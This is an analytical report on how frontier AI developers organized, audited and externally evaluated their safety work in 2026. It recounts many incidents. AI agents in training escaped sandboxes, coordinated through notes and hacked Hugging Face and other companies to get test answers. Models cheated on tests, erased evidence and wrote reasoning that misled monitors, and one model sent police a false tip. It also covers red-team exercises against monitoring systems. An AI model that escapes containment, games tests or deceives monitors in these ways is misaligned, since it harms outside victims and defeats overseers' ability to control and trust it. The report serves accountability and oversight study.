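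Preparedness was the safety team closest to the release decision and the one most closely tied to the tests and thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI launched it in October 2023 to study and guard against catastrophic risks (Daily Maverick, 2024). Its size has never been public, and it changed leaders often. OpenAI moved the team's first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. The next, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change at the time. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

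When Candela left, a spokesperson said several teams already shared the preparedness work, with different groups handling capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI nevertheless hired a new head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. He held the job for about five months.

In a larger reorganization in July 2026, Chen put all the safety teams under Mia Glaese, previously the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group for two years, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

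Then, in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied it on August 18. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to studying AI that improves itself. Both accounts describe senior staff dividing the work by subject, but they differ on whether the remaining arrangement still counts as a team.

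The same summer, OpenAI also lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and in 2025 chaired the Safety Advisory Group. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists both departures as part of a much wider turnover that included the heads of revenue and applications. One source described the executive departures as an overdue clearing out of underperformers, so it is risky to treat every exit as a protest about safety. Still, few of the people who ran OpenAI's safety work in 2024 continue to do so.

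### The other developers

Anthropic lists four main groups in its survey answer: alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), a frontier red team that looks for dangerous abilities, and a safeguards group. Former OpenAI safety staff founded the company, and it has benefited from later departures from OpenAI. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size or computing budgets of the four groups, so outsiders can't check how well its description of itself as a "safety research lab" matches its practice. Its safety leadership is also not fully separate from its research leadership, since Kaplan has a role in each.

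Meta has a team that combines preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and a separate AI security team. Google DeepMind gave no staffing information in its survey answers. It has no executive risk officer, so outsiders can't easily tell who would speak for its safety staff. The reviewers did not find a meaningful safety team at xAI. The survey had no question about whom safety teams report to, though companies could easily disclose this without revealing secrets.

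The survey asked each company how far it had put its safety framework into practice. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". The companies graded themselves, and their answers don't measure how demanding each framework is. A company that had fully implemented a thin policy would report more progress than one halfway through implementing a demanding policy.

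### Should safety staff sit together or apart?

OpenAI has defended dispersing its safety work in much the same way since 2024. After Superalignment closed, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for "a very tight feedback loop" and more testing of models under development, with less reliance on theories about future ones. In 2026 Chen told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, so safety staff needed an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches. Brockman defended the Preparedness changes by promising "deeper integration", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

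Placing safety testers in engineering teams has some advantages. A tester who works beside the engineers hears about a change to the model when they make it, and can suggest a fix before the design is settled. A central team that receives a nearly finished model nine days before launch can do little except object. The Next Web also points out that a central team can become an office that collects warnings nobody acts on, and that many security departments have moved their staff into engineering teams for this reason.

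Critics worry that spreading safety staff across groups leaves nobody whose job is to object. A researcher who reports a problem in their own group's model delays their colleagues' work and perhaps their own bonus. When a named team is responsible for catastrophic risk, regulators and staff can at least ask that team afterwards what it knew. It is much harder to hold several groups to account when each assumed another would give the warning.

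Superalignment's history doesn't fully support either view. The team was separate, famous and led by a co-founder, and it still lost its arguments over chips. Kahn's sources thought that after Sutskever's absence it lacked someone with enough influence to win a budget fight. Critics who simply want the old teams back are therefore asking for something that had already failed once. The history also weakens OpenAI's account of the closure, because better integration wouldn't obviously have solved the team's trouble getting chips.

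OpenAI's best evidence is its pause on Astra in early August 2026, about a week after the reported breakup of Preparedness, which shows that the company could still slow down. But nobody needed a dedicated team to notice that hacking ability had become dangerous, because other OpenAI models had just broken into a real company. A harder test would be ambiguous signs of danger, seen first by a research group whose own model they would delay. No such case under the new structure is public.

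The dispersal of preparedness work had also begun well before 2026. If the spokesperson's description in April 2025 was accurate, several teams at OpenAI already shared the work by the time of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. This suggests that spreading the work around hasn't made it obvious who is responsible for keeping the company's promises, though it doesn't prove that the structure caused the dispute. A former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

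The July 2026 change matters most when safety and research disagree. If each has its own head, a serious dispute has to go to someone above both, who then knows about it. Glaese holds both jobs and can settle the dispute alone. Glaese may do so wisely, and a former head of alignment is a more reassuring choice than most, but the arrangement depends on who holds both jobs. Although Glaese's post is outside product management, which Brockman runs, the research side has its own reasons to want a model finished.

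Both sides could get most of what they want if testers worked inside research groups while a small central group kept its own budget, saw all the results and could take complaints to the board. OpenAI's closest equivalent to that central group is its Safety Advisory Group, which isn't independent of the company's leadership. Integration is a good reason to move the testers, but the critics are right that it doesn't justify giving up an independent channel for objections.

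### The case for internal auditors

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The staff who run a business manage its day-to-day risks, a separate risk department sets limits and challenges their decisions, and internal auditors check the work of both. At a frontier developer, the engineers are like the business staff, and the safety team is like the risk department. Placing the safety team within the research division makes it less separate from the engineers, so the auditors become more important.

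In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone checks whether developers follow their own safety frameworks or whether their internal controls work, as opposed to testing particular models. They propose a team of internal auditors led by a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board. The board would approve a plan, usually for the next 12 months, that lists what the auditors will examine and why. The auditors would then send the board their findings, along with management's response to each problem, and later check whether the problems have been fixed.

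Gomez and colleagues describe audits at three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether the dangerous-ability tests reflect what the model can do, and whether classifiers hold up under attack. At the level of the surrounding systems, they check whether the company could detect misuse, protect its weights and contain an incident. At the governance level, they examine who makes decisions and on what information. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for any release that went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns, and for cases in which the framework stopped or changed a release. The second check is close to the question about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that Kolter declined to answer in public.

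Each level of audit misses some problems. Testing a model doesn't show whether a thief could copy it. Checking the monitoring systems can show that staff would notice an attack on the safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can produce a clean report on a company whose controls don't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched, and hackers exploited it.

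In principle, internal auditors may see any information they need, which the paper sorts into four kinds: structural records such as board minutes, written procedures, evidence of daily practice such as interviews and incident logs, and technical material such as test results and weights. Without interviews and incident logs, auditors can confirm only that a rule exists and makes sense as written, not whether staff follow it. Technical access allows the most thorough check but is also the most dangerous, since a leak of the weights could itself cause a catastrophe. To manage this risk, the paper suggests isolated computers that nobody can copy from, access that expires, and different permissions for different auditors. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

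It is harder to decide who should do the auditing. Employees know the company and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Those with the right technical skills are likely to come from the safety team, so they might audit controls they had built. The paper suggests a waiting period before they can do so. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may hope to sell the company consulting, and sensitive material would have to leave the company. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, with an in-house chief auditor who brings in specialists for particular jobs.

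Speed is perhaps the biggest practical problem with audits. Companies normally audit their riskiest areas once a year, while frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, by the paper's figures. Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks. GPT-4o's testers had nine days, so an auditor could not have examined that launch beforehand. More frequent audits would also make safety staff spend time on interviews and gathering documents instead of testing models. The paper suggests yearly audits of governance, more frequent ones for fast-changing risks, and automated checks on systems such as access logs. On this schedule, auditors would mostly catch bad habits after a few launches and rarely catch a particular bad launch in time.

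Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have auditors of some kind once they go public. Each company's board will decide whether those auditors look beyond the accounts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages this broader role by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for checking their management of severe risks and to report the results to the board.

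An auditor with access to OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets could have found within weeks that the company's 20 percent computing pledge to the Superalignment team had no agreed definition and that the team was getting far less. The auditor could not have ordered the company to give the team more chips. The finding would have gone to the board, which in November 2023 had lost three members who focused on AGI safety.

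## What the record shows about problems caught and missed

The public mostly hears about safety teams when they fail. Victims of a break-in may complain, but when staff find and fix a dangerous ability in time, the public sees at most a paragraph about it in a system card. If staff talk a chief executive out of a launch, outsiders may never hear of it. Companies supply nearly all the detailed facts about successes and failures, and they also write the first account of what went wrong.

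Incident counts are of limited use in judging how well safety teams catch problems. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some models had tried to get past monitors, and others had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing. But some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehavior, and most of the cases had caused no known harm. A company that searches harder will also find more cases. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces a large total. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs of a test it could not solve from inside the sandbox.

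One useful way to judge a safety team is to ask who noticed a problem, how soon, and what happened next. An effective team usually finds trouble before a victim or a rival does, and someone stops the activity while it is still small. Its tests before release predict fairly well how the model will behave later, and its first explanation of a failure holds up when others look more closely. Sometimes its findings delay a launch, which costs the company money. With an ineffective team, dangerous activity may continue even though the alarms work.

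### Mythos Preview and other changes of plan

The clearest public case of test results changing a release is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In the system card, Anthropic said it decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". Its hacking abilities mattered most. According to hugobowne's *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the card, Mythos Preview succeeded in 84 percent of attempts to exploit flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2 percent for Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model two months older.

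Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the work and reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The NSA has also used Mythos. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's 244-page model card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't making commercially available.

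According to the *Overview*, Anthropic's safety framework didn't require it to restrict the model. Staff found the danger and the leadership acted on it, as a safety team would hope, but a less willing leadership could have released the model without breaking the company's rules. Anthropic also benefited from the restriction, because partners paid for use beyond their credits and the warning that the model was too powerful for general release was strong advertising. Still, keeping its best model off the general market was a real sacrifice.

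The restriction lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked the relevant safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. The decision on Mythos Preview was therefore a delay that gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to prepare safeguards.

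OpenAI's pause in August 2026 also changed the company's plans. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources toward safety. According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Sam Altman still expected to release a new model soon but said the pause would affect later ones. Liu also quoted skeptics who asked how outsiders could verify that OpenAI had fixed the problem. Some suspected that "paused for safety" would become an excuse for a disappointing training run. However, OpenAI's models had broken into another company, which was independent evidence of danger in this case.

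Anthropic made its own pauses that summer, suspending some training as well as outside hacking tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies' pauses followed real-world incidents. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is better evidence of foresight because, as far as the public knows, the company acted before the model had attacked anyone outside it.

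### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in traces the first signs to May 2026, two months before the attack. Agents in training were given tasks they couldn't complete as specified, and some began leaving one another notes on a shared internal service. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team saw both the notes and the unauthorized access.

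On June 27 a security monitor raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the shared service crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, made repairs and let the hacking tests resume on July 7. The leaders of incident response still didn't realize that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

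Agents reached the internet again the next day. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to their test. They ran programs on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

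Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their own models might be responsible until July 20, after another internal alarm. They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on July 21. By July 23 OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models, but on July 29 it found another copy still running.

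OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. Its monitoring raised alarms several times, but the company failed to interpret them correctly and tell the right people. On June 27, staff were looking at the right activity and let it continue. OpenAI admits that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so OpenAI's release procedure, which involves the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by the chief executive, was of little use here. OpenAI argues, fairly, that the incident is weaker evidence about its products. The models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and in a test OpenAI built afterwards, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make such attacks over 100 times rarer. But an internal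 test can also put people at risk who aren't OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the models' behavior at the company over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company said it was separately reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about why people let them continue.

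### The second pause

On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around the network limits of its sandbox. The company's new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, according to Wu (吴, 2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. That was much better than in the summer, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to end the training run, longer than the 30 minutes it had allowed in August for ruling out a false alarm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to a failed kill switch. OpenAI called the incident less severe than earlier ones.

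OpenAI had also started reporting such behavior more regularly. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, and six reports covering the previous six months. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally.

More cases came out within days, some through outside researchers. Mills reported that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack others, including American government sites. Altman conceded that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, its second pause in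 three months. The company had released Astra three weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to look through its own records. On July 23, staff began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. They found suspicious cases that day, stopped all hacking tests, and identified three break-ins by the next day. The earliest break-in dated from April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. It had managed to reach two of the three affected organizations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

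In all three cases, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the tests. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and kept going after it recognized this. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's systems but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

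Evidence of the break-ins had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and staff found it within two days of looking. The company could therefore have caught them much earlier if it had reviewed its records more closely. Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring, or a more thorough review by itself or Irregular, would have helped.

The first search was also incomplete. Members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that there had been only three incidents, and Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic hadn't fully answered. In August, while gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic found a batch that its search had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

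Anthropic changed its explanation as well. In July it had said the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of making models act as their developers intend. In September it concluded that the models had misread evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It was also less reassured by the research model that had stopped its attack, because when staff reran that case from various points, the model usually continued.

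Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned it of misbehavior this serious. Testers had seen milder versions, including in Mythos Preview, but had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. They have since added one. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. A new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would still have missed the original case, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the case as a simulation. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch such behavior.

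Publishing the correction counts in Anthropic's favor, since few outsiders could have forced the company to publish it. The correction is also a reason to be careful with any company's first account of an incident, even if nobody has revised it since.

UK AISI found a separate case during its own testing and reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so the misconfiguration in Irregular's tests could not explain its behavior. By the end of August Anthropic had added monitoring, tightened its test environments and set security requirements for the firms that test its unreleased models.

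On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to government agencies, during tests and internal use. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was assigned to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Police first heard of this from Anthropic on October 7, nearly twelve weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never passed on to investigators.

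After Claude submitted a false tip, the police reminded AI companies that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training. It told the affected agencies and briefed the White House. It also suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations, according to its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The false tip did little damage, but it took no hacking skill and involved one of the company's weaker models, so developers can't prevent such incidents by watching only their most dangerous models.

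### Meta and Google

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that one of Meta's models had entered a real company's systems (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Much less detail is public about these cases, so it is hard to compare how quickly the two companies noticed or how well they responded.

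Four of the five main developers had models that broke into real systems during tests, and all four cases became public within about three months. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The problem is therefore hard to blame on one careless team. The companies were testing models for hacking ability, often with safeguards off, in environments that were less secure than they had assumed. Some people at OpenAI still regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, and researchers told Mills that simple fixes would prevent a repeat of parts of it. Other executives and researchers doubted that companies could anticipate every way around a restriction.

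### How the AI Safety Index grades the companies

The most systematic outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's index. Its Summer 2026 edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents, test results and answers to its survey. Seven reviewers then graded the companies in each area against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

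| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
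| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety", a company's plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control, is the weakest area across the industry. Anthropic ranked first in every area except risk assessment, where the institute put OpenAI narrowly ahead for its broad tests and use of outside testers.

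The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, seven weeks before the first of the summer's disclosures. By then, Anthropic's January break-in and the earliest of the three it would disclose in July had happened, and OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission, but the reviewers had no way of knowing this. Their grades for risk assessment therefore reflect the testing that companies had carried out and reported, and provide little evidence of whether staff would notice trouble or act on it.

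The index also rewards openness, partly by grading it as a separate area. This is reasonable because a company that publishes little can't show that it is safe, but a secretive company with good internal controls would get a poor grade. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organized, which measures agreement with the institute's cause as much as safety. The broad ranking is probably sound, since the gaps between the top three companies and the bottom three are large, but the difference between Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C is too small to mean much.

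### Doubts among staff

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 24, 2026), Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

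The sources gave two main reasons for their doubts. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and some have written misleading accounts of it for the monitors. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

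All the sources were anonymous, and nobody knows what share of the two companies' several thousand employees agrees with them. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the companies' own documents support much of the sources' technical case. OpenAI's investigators found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led up to the Hugging Face attack, and that models had sometimes tried to erase the evidence. Anthropic found that a model's reasoning could mislead a monitor.

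An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and cited a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. The spokesperson also argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good answer to a proposal staff were debating to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and withholding it from the public did not protect anyone from that attack.

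### The statement against Anthropic

Six days earlier, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported it in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter.

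Some signers were safety researchers, and others were accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They are very unlikely to have all had the same objection, so the length of the list is weak evidence for any particular objection. Anthropic answers the charge about pausing with Jared Kaplan's February argument against stopping alone. Critics can fairly reply that this argument lets the company keep racing until everyone else agrees to stop.

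The record of 2026 doesn't show Anthropic to be less safe than its rivals. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI, Meta and Google also had break-ins. But the statement didn't need to show that Anthropic was the worst, since the best of the nine companies in the index can still be unsafe. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

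## What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators test a developer's models or review its safety work without belonging to the developer. Unless a law gives them a right to information, the developer decides what they can see beyond what is already public. The developer also often has a say in what they publish.

### Testing a model from outside

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released model, looking for dangerous answers, ways around its refusals, and mistakes in the company's claims. But if the model refuses to help design a pathogen, an evaluator can't tell whether it could have helped. This testing also starts only after release, and it misses any model that the company uses only internally.

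Outsiders with early access to a model can report a problem while the company still has time to fix it. OpenAI has offered this access since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it had outside groups test for deception, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things.

Even with early access, evaluators may not be able to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR didn't have enough hard tasks to find the model's limits. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

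A developer can also give testers a version of the model without safeguards. The testers can then measure what a thief who stole the weights, or a customer who got around the refusals, could do with the model.

UK AISI ran a test of this kind on the two models that OpenAI had rated Critical in cybersecurity. It published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks, and this one imitates a company's network. UK AISI had hardened it and had not deliberately planted any way to break in. Working without human help, both models compromised the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network, Claude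 Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

UK AISI concluded, correctly, that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. But the conditions favored the attacker, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to well-defended real systems, which a simulation can only approximate. Still, both models did original security research during the test. UK AISI's result adds important evidence because Irregular, the firm OpenAI hired, had not seen Astra succeed against a fully hardened target.

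The result appeared three months after OpenAI released Astra, and it confirmed a rating that was already the highest on OpenAI's scale. An outside check matters more when a company has rated its model too low. Because the safeguards were off, the test did not show whether they were good enough to justify the release.

### Looking inside the company

No test of a finished model could have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, cites this case as a reason to give outside evaluators deeper access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that late testing also misses weaknesses in a company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every use of a model. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes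 that it is being tested.

A tester who reads only a model's answers may not realize that the model behaved well because it had noticed the test. Access to the model's written reasoning helps with this problem. Training records can reveal whether the developer rewarded cheating and how early the misbehavior began. Neither the reasoning nor the records are completely reliable. Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and investigators can miss records, as Anthropic's staff did in July.

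In early 2026, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses each company as a whole instead of a particular model, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. METR could disclose only the private information that the developers approved.

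Evaluators with access to internal documents can compare a company's public statements with its private assessments. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without the private report, outsiders couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

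Like internal auditors, outside evaluators need to talk to staff. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Interviews can reveal disagreements that were never written down, or show that two teams each thought the other was watching for a problem. They depend on employees being candid and on the evaluator knowing what to ask.

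Evaluators who work inside a company can also attack its defenses. One METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR's *Updates* later lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities that the companies might otherwise have learned of from a misbehaving model.

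### The agreements of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called on every frontier developer to do the same. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

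Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
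|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad, with access like an employee's | Specific questions for each evaluator |
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's promise | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Support from the company | Equipment and workspace | For Transluce, computing power, equipment and workspace, but no payment |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
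| Timing of publication | No veto for Anthropic | OpenAI can request delays |
| Continuation | Anthropic can withdraw access | Further work needs OpenAI's agreement |

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees working at Anthropic can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

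Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's findings was new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had little confidential information to reveal.

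The first assessment with much deeper access came out on November 5. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

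Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help others do the same, which would make the danger worse. But readers must then trust METR's judgment instead of the company's. That is an improvement because METR doesn't profit from the models, but outsiders can't correct METR if it has misread the evidence.

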